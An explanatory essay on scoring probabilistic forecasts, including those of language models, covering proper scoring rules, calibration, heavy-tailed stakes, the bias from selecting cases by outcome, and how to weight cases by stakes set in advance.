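# Scoring AI judgment when rare, high-stakes cases carry most of the value

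## How forecasts are scored, and why averages hide rare cases

Forecast evaluation is the branch of statistics that scores predictions against what later happened. Meteorologists, who call it verification, developed many of its methods. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence, both weather models that learn from past data and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can answer a question about an election or a price with a probability. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), for instance, gives language models questions from prediction markets, with no other context, and grades their probabilities with a formula from 1950.

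A forecasting system's score is nearly always an average over many cases. An average is adequate when the cases matter about equally. But when a few cases, such as a flood or a bank failure, account for most of the value of forecasting, a system can be right almost every time and still be worthless because it misses those few.

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States, and he claimed an overall accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6% for the first three months. According to the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, Finley made 2,803 forecasts, and there was a tornado in 51 of those cases. He predicted 28 of the tornadoes, missed 23 and raised 72 false alarms, so he was right 96.6% of the time. A critic pointed out that someone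 who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, despite missing every tornado.

### Probability forecasts and honest scores

Finley's yes-or-no answers were point forecasts, which give a single value without saying how sure the forecaster is. A probability forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, it is one number, such as a 30% chance of rain. For a quantity such as rainfall or storm damage, it is a whole distribution, usually written as a function $F(z)$, the probability that the quantity is $z$ or less. Only a probability forecast can convey that a disaster is unlikely but quite possible.

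A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number. A lower number is better in the convention of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, though some older work counts the other way. The best-known rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no event it is

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2,$$

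where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so its values are twice as large.)

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) warns that under a bad scoring scheme, forecasters may end up "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. Brier's remedy has a property that statisticians now call propriety. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ cannot get a better expected score by stating any other probability, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse expected score.

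For the Brier score, one line of calculus settles the matter. With probability $q$ the event happens and the score is $(1-p)^2$; with probability $1-q$ it doesn't and the score is $p^2$. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = p^2-2pq+q, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}=2p-2q,$$

and the derivative is zero only at $p=q$, where the curve has its lowest point. The honest probability wins. The expected score there is $q(1-q)$, which is not zero: even a forecaster who knows a coin is fair gets 0.25 on it. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, works out the price of a mistake too. A forecaster whose probability is off by $\varepsilon$ pays an extra $\varepsilon^2$ on average, whatever the true probability was.

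Many sensible-looking scoring formulas are not proper. One example is the absolute error $|p-y|$, used in place of the squared error. If the forecaster believes the event has probability $q$, the expected error is $q+p(1-2q)$. This rises with $p$ whenever $q$ is below one half, so the best forecast is zero. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of a flood would therefore get the best expected score by forecasting 0%. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a milder form of the same defect because it treats 1% and 49% as the same answer.

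The log score, $-\log p(y)$, is another strictly proper rule. Here $p(y)$ is the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the density) that the forecaster gave to what happened. Unlike the Brier score, which is at most 1, the log score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. This is one reason Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, prefers scores of this family.

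For quantities, meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ equals 1 if the outcome $y$ is at most $z$, and 0 otherwise. For any single threshold $z$, $F(z)$ is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be $z$ or less, and the squared term is the Brier score for that yes-or-no forecast. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every threshold.

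Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of no storm damage, a 30% chance of 1 million in damage and a 20% chance of 3 million. The forecast probability that damage is at or below a threshold is 0.5 for thresholds between 0 and 1 million, and 0.8 for thresholds between 1 and 3 million. If there is no damage, the CRPS is $0.5^2\times1+0.2^2\times2=0.33$. If the damage is 3 million, it is $0.5^2\times1+0.8^2\times2=1.53$. Both scores are in millions, like the damage. For a point forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

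### Calibration and discrimination

A score combines several qualities of a forecast into one number, and two of them, calibration and discrimination, are worth measuring separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study that combines the forecasts of several language models, gives the example that about 70% of all forecasts at 0.7 should come true. Discrimination is the ability to separate cases that turn out differently, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of a storm before every storm and 10% before every calm day discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

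The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event got a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event (ties count half), so 0.5 means no skill and 1 means perfect separation. Halving well-calibrated forecasts makes them too low but doesn't change their AUROC.

Calibration can also make a less informative forecaster look better. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and ask of each whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one forecast in a hundred comes true, but provides no information about which cardinal is more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the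 eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster's calibration looks much worse, because one front-runner in five wins instead of one in ten. (A single conclave is very weak evidence that 10% was wrong, but a calibration table would still show the gap.) The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors the second forecaster, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first.

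These measures can rank forecasters differently in real tests too. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested several forecasting agents on news questions whose answers emerged the next day. Using the same language model, the agent OpenClaw picked the right answer 71.9% of the time and the agent MAS 70.3%, but MAS had the better Brier score and a higher AUROC (0.808 against 0.749).

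Hoessly stresses that a good Brier score does not prove good calibration. The Joint Working Group warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill. By the $q(1-q)$ formula above, a forecaster who knows only an event's long-run frequency, or base rate, $b$, scores $b(1-b)$ on average: 0.25 for coin flips, 0.0475 for events with a 5% base rate, and about 0.001 for events that happen once in a thousand cases.

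*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares every score with the base-rate forecaster's score. This comparison is sound, but turning it into a ratio can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Meteorologists often report such a ratio, called a "skill score". Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The problem shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

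### Heavy tails

How much the rare cases matter depends on how the stakes are distributed. The tail of a distribution is its extreme end, and a tail is heavy when very large values are too likely to ignore. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, contrasts heavy-tailed distributions with the Gaussian, or bell curve. On a bell curve, a value more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 700 times rarer than one more than two above it. Under a Pareto distribution, the standard heavy-tailed example, each doubling of a value divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, say four, so very large values remain plausible.

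Wealth and insurance claims are both heavy-tailed. *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, by Wierman, cites a figure that the top 1% of a population owns 40% of the wealth, so the average wealth of a hundred people picked at random depends heavily on whether one of the very rich is among them. According to IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution*, the largest observation in a heavy-tailed sample is often comparable in size to all the others put together, and a single catastrophic claim can dominate an insurance portfolio.

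If the harm from an AI system's mistakes has a heavy tail, most of a year's harm may come from the single worst mistake. An average that counts that mistake as just one entry among thousands doesn't measure that harm.

### Fifty coin-flips and fifty rare events

Paleka and colleagues give a small example of how much an average score can hide. A test has 100 questions. Fifty are coin-flips, with a 50% base rate, and fifty concern rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster answers every rare-event question correctly, with a probability of 0 or 1, but has no idea about the coin-flips. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin-flips.

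| Forecaster | Coin-flips | Rare events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on the rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Better on the coin-flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The forecaster who foresees every rare event has a much worse average Brier score than the other forecaster, so a benchmark that ranks systems by that average would choose the other forecaster.

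The winner's 0.15 on coin-flips takes real skill. A forecaster could get that score by sorting the fifty questions into one half with an 82% chance and another with an 18% chance. But no skill on the rare events could have matched it, because the most anyone can gain there is 0.0475 per question, and the winner gained 0.10 on the coin-flips. Paleka and colleagues make a stronger claim, that no skill at very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. Telling those apart improves the score by 0.01 per question, so with equal numbers of questions the claim holds only for base rates below about 1%, though many of the disasters that people most want to foresee are that rare. At the 5% base rate in their own example, perfect forecasts of the rare events would more than make up the difference.

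Suppose a wrong call on a coin-flip question costs $1. A disaster costs $1,000 if nobody has prepared for it, and preparing costs $100 and prevents the loss. On average, 2.5 of the fifty rare events will happen. A user who relies on the rare-event specialist prepares for exactly those, which costs $250, and gets 25 coin-flips wrong, for a total of $275. A user who relies on the coin-flip specialist sees a 5% chance of disaster on every rare question. That is an expected loss of $50, so the user reasonably declines to spend $100 on each. The disasters then cost $2,500, and the wrong coin-flip calls cost about $9. This user loses roughly nine times as much as the first, even though the coin-flip specialist has the better score.

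The Brier average doesn't account for stakes, so it would have been the same however much harm a disaster had done. Every question has the same weight, and within a question, a forecast that is off by $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon^2$ to the expected score, whatever the true probability. Saying 55% when the truth is 50% therefore adds 0.0025, and so does saying 0% when the truth is 5%. The first error would rarely change anyone's plans, but if the question is whether a dam will fail, the second means telling people who live below it that it cannot. For a one-in-a-thousand event, saying 0% adds only one millionth.

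This is not specific to the Brier score. On the 100 questions, the log score brings the two specialists much closer, at about 0.347 and 0.338, but the coin-flip specialist still wins. Both scores are proper, so propriety doesn't help us choose between them. In the long run, a proper score ranks a forecaster who knows all the true probabilities first, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. All real forecasters are imperfect, so choosing a score also means deciding which mistakes matter.

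Grading forecasters only on the disasters that occurred rewards those who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after this problem. A scoring method should give high-stakes cases more weight while keeping an honest probability the forecaster's best strategy.

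## Why cases must not be chosen by their outcome

Public judgments of forecasters usually come after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues recount that the economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis won a reputation for superior foresight. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012, after a trial over the failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

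To judge both groups fairly, we would also need to know how many of the crises those economists predicted never came, and how often the seismologists were right not to raise an alarm.

### A simulation in which the perfect forecaster loses

Lerch and colleagues show what happens without the rest of the record. In their simulation each outcome is a signal plus noise. The signal accounts for a third of the variance and the noise for two thirds, and the outcomes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A "perfect" forecaster sees the signal and reports the correct distribution around it. A second forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. An "extremist" sees the signal too, but adds 2.5 to every forecast. These are the average errors over 10,000 cases, and then over only the largest 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64:

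| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, largest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution only | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

Over all cases the extremist's squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but on the cases with the largest outcomes it is lower. The ranking reverses in the same way under the CRPS and the log score. Both are proper scores, so using a proper score does not prevent the reversal when cases are chosen by their outcome.

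An outcome reaches the top 5% partly because of its signal and partly by luck, which no forecaster can predict. Since the signal accounts for a third of the variance, cases with an outcome of 2 have an average signal of only 0.67. The perfect forecast is therefore 1.33 too low on average in those cases. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high, so the extremist is closer. The same is true for every outcome above about 1.9.

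Lerch and colleagues add that the reversal depends on weak predictability: when the signal is strong, the perfect forecaster wins on the extremes too. That is true of a bias as large as 2.5, which beats the perfect forecast on squared error only if noise makes up more than about 60% of the variance. Smaller exaggerations are another matter. If noise is a share $s$ of the variance, adding a constant $b$ to the perfect forecast changes the mean squared error on the selected cases by

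$$b^2-2bsm,$$

where $m$ is the average of the selected outcomes, here about 2.06. This is negative for every $b$ between 0 and $2sm$. Even with a noise share of only 10%, someone who adds anything up to 0.4 beats the perfect forecaster on the extremes. Better predictability shrinks the reward for exaggerating, but some reward remains as long as there is any noise at all.

### The proof

Choosing cases by outcome is an extreme form of weighting them by outcome, because each discarded case gets a weight of zero. In *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved that multiplying a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that varies with the outcome makes the score improper. They also developed other weighted scores that stay proper.

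The argument takes a few lines. Let $g(y)$ be the probability the forecaster really gives to outcome $y$, let $f$ be the distribution the forecaster reports, and let $S(f,y)$ be a proper score. The expected weighted score is

$$\sum_y g(y)\,w(y)\,S(f,y)=W\sum_y g_w(y)\,S(f,y), \qquad g_w(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{W}, \qquad W=\sum_y w(y)\,g(y).$$

The constant $W$ does not depend on the report, so the forecaster can ignore it. What remains is the ordinary expected score of somebody who believes $g_w$, and since $S$ is proper, the best report for such a person is $g_w$. The forecaster who believes $g$ should therefore report $g_w$ as well. The two are the same only if every outcome the forecaster thinks possible has the same weight. (For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums.)

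In the simulation above, scoring only outcomes over 1.64 is the same as giving those outcomes a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The forecast that scores best then assigns no probability to anything under 1.64, even though 95% of outcomes fall there.

Professional statisticians have made this mistake. A 2007 economics paper multiplied the log score by a weight that depended on the outcome, to focus on a region of interest. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, note that this favors forecasts that put too much probability in that region. They also describe a repair, which is to reweight the forecast in the same way before scoring it, so that an honest forecaster's reweighted report matches the reweighted truth. But the repaired score does not depend on the total probability a forecast gives the region. It can be used to grade a forecast of how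 losses would be distributed in a crash, but not a forecast of how likely a crash is. Holzmann and Klar therefore add a separate yes-or-no score for whether the outcome lands in the region.

Outcome weighting can also reward forecasts that are too low. Absolute percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, which gives each error a weight of $1/y$, so the largest outcomes count least. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value averages about 1. A statistician who knew the process predicted the true mean every day, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. Their absolute errors were nearly equal, at 0.97 for the statistician and 0.96 for the pessimist, but the statistician's absolute percentage error was about 18 times as large. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, absolute percentage error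 was more popular than squared error or absolute error. A company that uses it to choose a model of losses will tend to pick one that underestimates them.

### Yes-or-no events

For a yes-or-no event, suppose the evaluator multiplies the Brier score by $w$ whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $r$ expects

$$w\,p\,(1-r)^2+(1-p)\,r^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

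$$r=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

Weighting cases by their outcome multiplies the odds a forecaster should report to get the best expected score. If failures get a weight of 100, someone who believes a dam has a 1% chance of failing does best by reporting about 50%. The expected penalty is then 0.50, compared with 0.98 for reporting 1%. The proof above covers any proper score, so switching to the log score would not help.

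| Honest probability | Best report, weight 10 | Best report, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 96.2% |

As the weight on events that happened grows, the best report approaches 100%, which is also the best report when the evaluator looks only at those events. A weight fixed beforehand, such as the number of people living below the dam, doesn't change the best report, because it multiplies the terms for both outcomes equally.

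People often have a good reason to want the weight. If missing a dam failure is 100 times as bad as a needless evacuation, people should act on quite small risks, but they can do that with honest probabilities. The weighted report passes 50% exactly when the honest probability passes $1/(1+w)$, or about 1% here, so a user who evacuates at 1% takes the same actions as one who trusts the inflated number and evacuates at 50%. The honest number also remains useful to an insurer or a hospital with different stakes.

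### Class weights and rebalanced training data

Machine learning engineers often weight by outcome on purpose, in training. Under class weighting, an error on a rare class, such as patients with pneumonia, counts more heavily than an error on a common one. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, give the best prediction for any number of classes. If $q_y$ is the true probability of class $y$ and $w_y$ its weight, a model that minimizes the weighted loss should output

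$$\frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_k w_k\,q_k},$$

which for two classes is the formula for $r$ above. Changing the training data has the same effect in principle. An engineer who discards 98 of every 99 healthy patients has in effect given the sick ones a weight of 99.

Autor and colleagues found that training with weights can backfire even for people who want the inflated outputs. They trained some networks on chest X-rays with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, and others without weights, then adjusted the unweighted networks' outputs with the formula. The second method did 7% better, even when judged by the weighted loss, and its worst run of five beat the best run of the first. The advantage was smaller for other conditions, down to 1.4%. They argue that a heavy weight leaves the model little to gain from learning. At 99 to 1, a true probability of 5% should become 84% and one of 50% should become 99%,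 so the model can do fairly well by giving a high answer to nearly everything.

Medical researchers usually rebalance their data until it has as many sick patients as healthy ones. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, and tested the models on patients in the original proportions. Rebalancing did not improve discrimination (the AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method), and it worsened Brier scores by 0.029 to 0.080. Few researchers would have noticed the worse Brier scores. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular technique that makes artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones, searched 76 papers and found none that evaluated a method with the Brier score or a calibration plot.

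### When the distortion can be undone

If the weight is known, one can solve the formula for the honest probability:

$$p=\frac{r}{r+w(1-r)}.$$

With a weight of 100, a reported 50.3% converts back to 1%. This conversion works only if selection depended only on the outcome and the model's forecasts fully reflect the weight, and either condition can fail. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested several kinds of rebalancing on five public datasets, using models that combine many decision trees. It measured expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened.

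Without rebalancing, the error was 0.052. Discarding common cases raised it to 0.186, but class weights raised it only to 0.058, a much smaller increase than the formula would suggest. This is probably because deep trees keep splitting the training data until most of the final groups contain a single class, and no weight can change the proportions in such a group. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, an early theoretical paper on unequal error costs, argued that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. Dividing out a weight that never affected the model's probabilities would make them far too low.

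Artificial cases violate the other condition. Liu reports that the correction for known rates repairs a model trained on fewer common cases but fails for one trained on interpolated rare cases, because interpolation also changes what the rare cases look like. Refitting the probabilities on held-out real cases cut the error from 0.061 to 0.021. That may not always be enough, because in simulations covered by *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, recalibration could not fully repair the damage. On Liu's most lopsided dataset, with 70 common cases for each rare one, discarding common cases raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set that remained, about 50 cases. But the comparison set was both tiny and balanced, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing.

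Evaluators can grade a random sample of the non-events and weight it to correct for the known sampling rate. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) deals with wars, vetoes and infections, where non-events outnumber events by dozens to thousands of times, so grading every non-event by hand would be wasteful. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, 50 of them events. An evaluator can keep all 50 events and a random one in 50 of the other 9,950 cases, which makes 199, and count each of those 199 fifty times. The expected total score is the same as it would be over all 10,000 cases, so the honest probability is still the best report. The score is noisier, though, because each sampled non-event stands in for fifty.

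### Test questions written from the news

Evaluations of language models can end up with cases selected by outcome even when nobody intended it or recorded the selection rate. Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test a model on past events that occurred after its training data ends. Some have a language model write the questions from news articles, and Paleka and colleagues point out that the news mostly covers things that happened. For example, news outlets would report that schools closed in Nevada but not that schools stayed open in Washington.

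One question in such a set is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Another is whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases. The answer to both is yes. Anyone asked beforehand should have given each a tiny probability, and would have scored terribly. Paleka and colleagues estimate, by what they admit is a subjective judgment, that over 90% of the questions in that set are too specific for anybody to have asked in advance.

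A small language model from 2021 was also trained to answer from the wording of the questions alone, without any news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%, and up to 80% of the four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. On questions from forecasting sites, it got only 55% right for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold. Selection by outcome can't fully explain these results, because a bias toward "yes" doesn't help with four-option questions. The wording must also contain other clues to the answers.

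A partial fix is to add an altered copy of each question with the opposite answer. That removes the reward for always answering yes, but it can leave a set with far more yeses than occur in reality. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how language models use news in forecasting, drew on 734 questions from prediction platforms, where people write the questions before the answer is known, and only 15% of the answers were yes. If events happen 15% of the time but make up half of a test set, each event counts about 5.7 times as much as a non-event, relative to their real frequencies. A model that estimates a 5% chance would then get the best expected score by reporting 23%. In practice the distortion is worse, because journalists and question writers select stories for their details as well as their outcomes, and no single weight can correct for that.

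Deadlines can also select cases by their outcome. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set that included only questions settled by January 2024. The answer had to be yes, since nobody could have confirmed a no until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had settled early. Questions about disasters are especially prone to this, because people tend to ask whether one will happen by some distant date, and only a disaster that occurs can settle such a question early. The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test.

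Disasters can also be missing from a test set. Journalists write less about a company after it shuts down, so a question generator that uses later news is unlikely to produce a question about the company's revenue in the following quarters. That question would have been reasonable the year before the shutdown, and the correct answer would have been zero.

### What a collection of disasters can still show

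An engineer who tests a safety monitor on a library of past incidents selects even more strongly by outcome, because the library contains no uneventful cases. An organization that reviews its forecasting system only after a failure does the same. A monitor that always raises the alarm would get a perfect score on such a test. Inverse weights can't correct this, because they can only adjust for cases that are in the sample.

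The library can still provide a miss rate, the share of disasters that the system failed to flag. Incidents may be the only practical way to measure this when disasters are very rare. But a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of uneventful cases in which the system raised an alarm. Finley, the tornado forecaster of 1884, had a miss rate of 45%. On a test made up of the tornado cases alone, someone who forecast a tornado every day would have missed none and beaten him. Over the other 2,752 cases, that person's false-alarm rate would have been 100%, and Finley's was 2.6%. Even that rate made 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts wrong, because tornadoes were so rare. For rare events, it therefore helps to report the share of alarms that were false too.

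For probability forecasts, the Brier score can be computed separately for events and non-events, an older proposal that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) compares to reporting hit rates and correct rejections separately. Neither score is proper alone, because a forecaster can get a perfect score on events by always saying 100%, and on non-events by always saying 0%. Averaging the two scores equally doesn't solve this. With a base rate of 1%, it gives each event 99 times the weight of a non-event, so a forecaster who knows only the base rate gets the best expected score by saying 50%. The two scores have to be weighted by how often events and non-events really occur.

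Incident libraries also leave out disasters that people prevented or failed to record. If operators already act on a system's warnings, the cases it caught may never become incidents, so a miss rate calculated from the library will make the system look worse than it is.

### Grouping by forecast

Grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids the dilemma. If forecasts are honest and make full use of the forecaster's information, the outcomes in each group should be distributed as forecast. Lerch and colleagues recommend this kind of check, and it exposes the extremist in their simulation. The extremist's central estimates are 2.5 too high in every group. For example, outcomes average 1 when the extremist's estimate is 3.5, just as they do when the perfect forecaster's estimate is 1.

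A review after a failure can work the same way. Suppose a system gave a 1% chance to a dam failure that then happened. The reviewers should pull up every case in which it gave about a 1% chance. If there were 2,000 and the event happened in about 20, including the dam failure, the forecast was reasonable. If it happened in 100, the system understates risk, and the reviewers needed the 1,900 uneventful cases as well as the 100 disasters to learn this.

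Grouping cases by forecast is safe for checking calibration, but not for deciding which cases enter an average score. If only forecasts above 20% counted, a forecaster could avoid the penalty on a difficult case by saying 19%. A forecaster cannot do this when cases are grouped by facts known before the forecast, such as the season or the number of people at risk.

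## Setting the weights from the stakes before the outcome is known

A stake weight is a weight set using what is known before the forecast, such as the number of people living below a dam. It lets an evaluator count some cases more heavily without giving the forecaster a reason to exaggerate.

Let $x$ be everything known about a case beforehand, $w(x)>0$ its weight, and $S(p,Y)$ a proper score for the report $p$ when the outcome is $Y$. Then

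$$\mathbb{E}[\,w(x)\,S(p,Y)\mid x\,]=w(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\,S(p,Y)\mid x\,].$$

The weight is a positive constant by the time the forecaster chooses $p$, so the honest report minimizes the expected score with or without the weight. This holds for each case, and therefore for any weighted average of cases. A weight of zero would make all reports equally good, so the forecaster would have no reason to be honest. Evaluators should also set the weights before they see any results, so that they can't choose weights that favor a particular system.

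### What the weights change

Stake weights don't change the best report, but they do change how much each error counts.

In the earlier test with fifty coin-flips and fifty rare events, the coin-flip specialist had the better Brier score. Suppose each rare-event question now has a weight of $w$ and each coin-flip a weight of 1. Up to a common factor, the rare-event specialist scores $0.25$ and the coin-flip specialist scores $0.15+0.0475w$, so the rare-event specialist does better when $w$ exceeds about 2.1. With a weight of 100, the weighted averages are 0.002 for the rare-event specialist and 0.049 for the coin-flip specialist.

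Weights can also change what a limited forecaster reports. Suppose a crude model has to give two dams the same probability of failure. One stands above a town and has a 1% chance of failing, and the other stands above farmland and has a 5% chance. Without weights, a forecast of 3% gives the best expected Brier score. If the town's dam has a weight of 99 and the other a weight of 1, the best forecast is 1.04%. That is almost exactly right for the town's dam and nearly four points too low for the other. It is also too low on average, so the weights have made the model less well calibrated. A better model that could give each dam its own probability would report 1% and 5% with or without the weights.

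Research time is limited too. Learning the answer to a question with a 50% chance of yes improves the expected Brier score by 0.25, but learning the answer to one with a 1% chance improves it by only 0.0099. A forecaster with time to research one of them should pick the 1% question only if its weight is more than about 25 times as large.

Weights on training cases can lose their effect when a model can fit every case, because it doesn't have to accept errors on some cases to avoid errors on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favor of one animal. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect on the share of pictures the networks labeled as dogs. Those weights were set by class, but the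 same reasoning applies to weights set by stakes. It doesn't apply to evaluation, because every model makes some errors on new cases, and the weights multiply those errors.

### Two ways to spoil a weight

As the previous section showed, a weight that depends on the outcome makes a proper score improper. An evaluator can easily introduce such a weight by accident, for example by weighting flood forecasts by the damage each flood caused. Every dry day then gets a weight of zero, so a forecaster can get the best score by forecasting a flood every day. The value of the property on the flood plain would be a safe weight because it doesn't depend on whether a flood happens.

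A weight that depends on the forecaster's own report also fails. Suppose the weight is the reported probability, so that confident warnings count more. The weighted Brier score is then $p(p-y)^2$, and reporting zero always gives zero loss, even when the event happens. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of a flood expects a loss of 0.063 from reporting 30% and no loss from reporting 0%.

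Machine learning engineers use a weight of this kind in focal loss, which multiplies the log score by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. This concentrates training on cases the model finds hard. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, calculate that with $\gamma=2$ the best report for an event with an 80% chance is about 62%. Their formula implies that the best report for a 1% chance is about 15%. Focal loss can still be useful in training, because networks trained on proper scores tend to be overconfident on new data and the pull toward 50% offsets this. But it would be a very misleading way to grade forecasts of rare disasters.

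### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to set weights is from the money at stake, such as the amount of a transfer, which a bank knows before it decides whether to check for fraud. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) derives a separate decision threshold for each transfer, because missing a fraudulent one costs more when the amount is larger. If a check costs $10 and saves the whole amount when it finds fraud, the bank should check a $1,000 transfer once the chance of fraud reaches 1%, but a $20 transfer only once it reaches 50%.

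When outcomes have no price, experts can rate the stakes. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 medical cases based on real requests for specialist advice and listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take. Three physicians independently rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm a mistake would do. An action counted as severe only if all three agreed, and otherwise dropped to a lower tier. This rule prevents one alarmist rater from inflating the weights, but it also lowers the weight of a danger that only one specialist recognized. The AI systems made errors with potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so weighting only harmful advice would have missed most of them.

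Expert time is expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to judge the stakes. These judges can disagree widely. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a test of medical answers, one model's ratings of social harm were 2.08 times the average for the whole jury, and another's ratings of informational harm were 0.40 times the average. Taking the jury's median limits the influence of any single judge, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Still, when models compared the importance of rubric criteria in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the resulting weights gave more accurate grades than equal weights on all four benchmarks tested.

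### UtilityBench: a separate cost for each question

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to set the penalty for a wrong answer to each of 15,000 questions. Half the questions have checkable answers and come from 17 existing tests in fields such as law, medicine and programming. The other half lack essential information or rest on a false premise, so a model should refuse to answer. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point. A wrong answer loses $L$ points, where $L$ varies by question, and a needless refusal loses $C$ points, where $C$ is 2 in the main test.

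Seven language models compared the questions in groups of four. In each group, a model picked the question where a wrong answer would have the worst consequences for an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where the consequences would be mildest. Lei and colleagues used a statistical model to turn these choices into a weight for a wrong answer on each question. The weights range from 0.07 to 104.7. They fixed the median at 2, citing research that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

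The ratio between two questions' weights represents the odds that a judge would call the first question's consequences worse, not how many times worse they are. Judges would almost always agree that two deaths are worse than one, and that a thousand deaths are worse than one, so both comparisons could produce similar ratios. The scale therefore probably understates the largest stakes.

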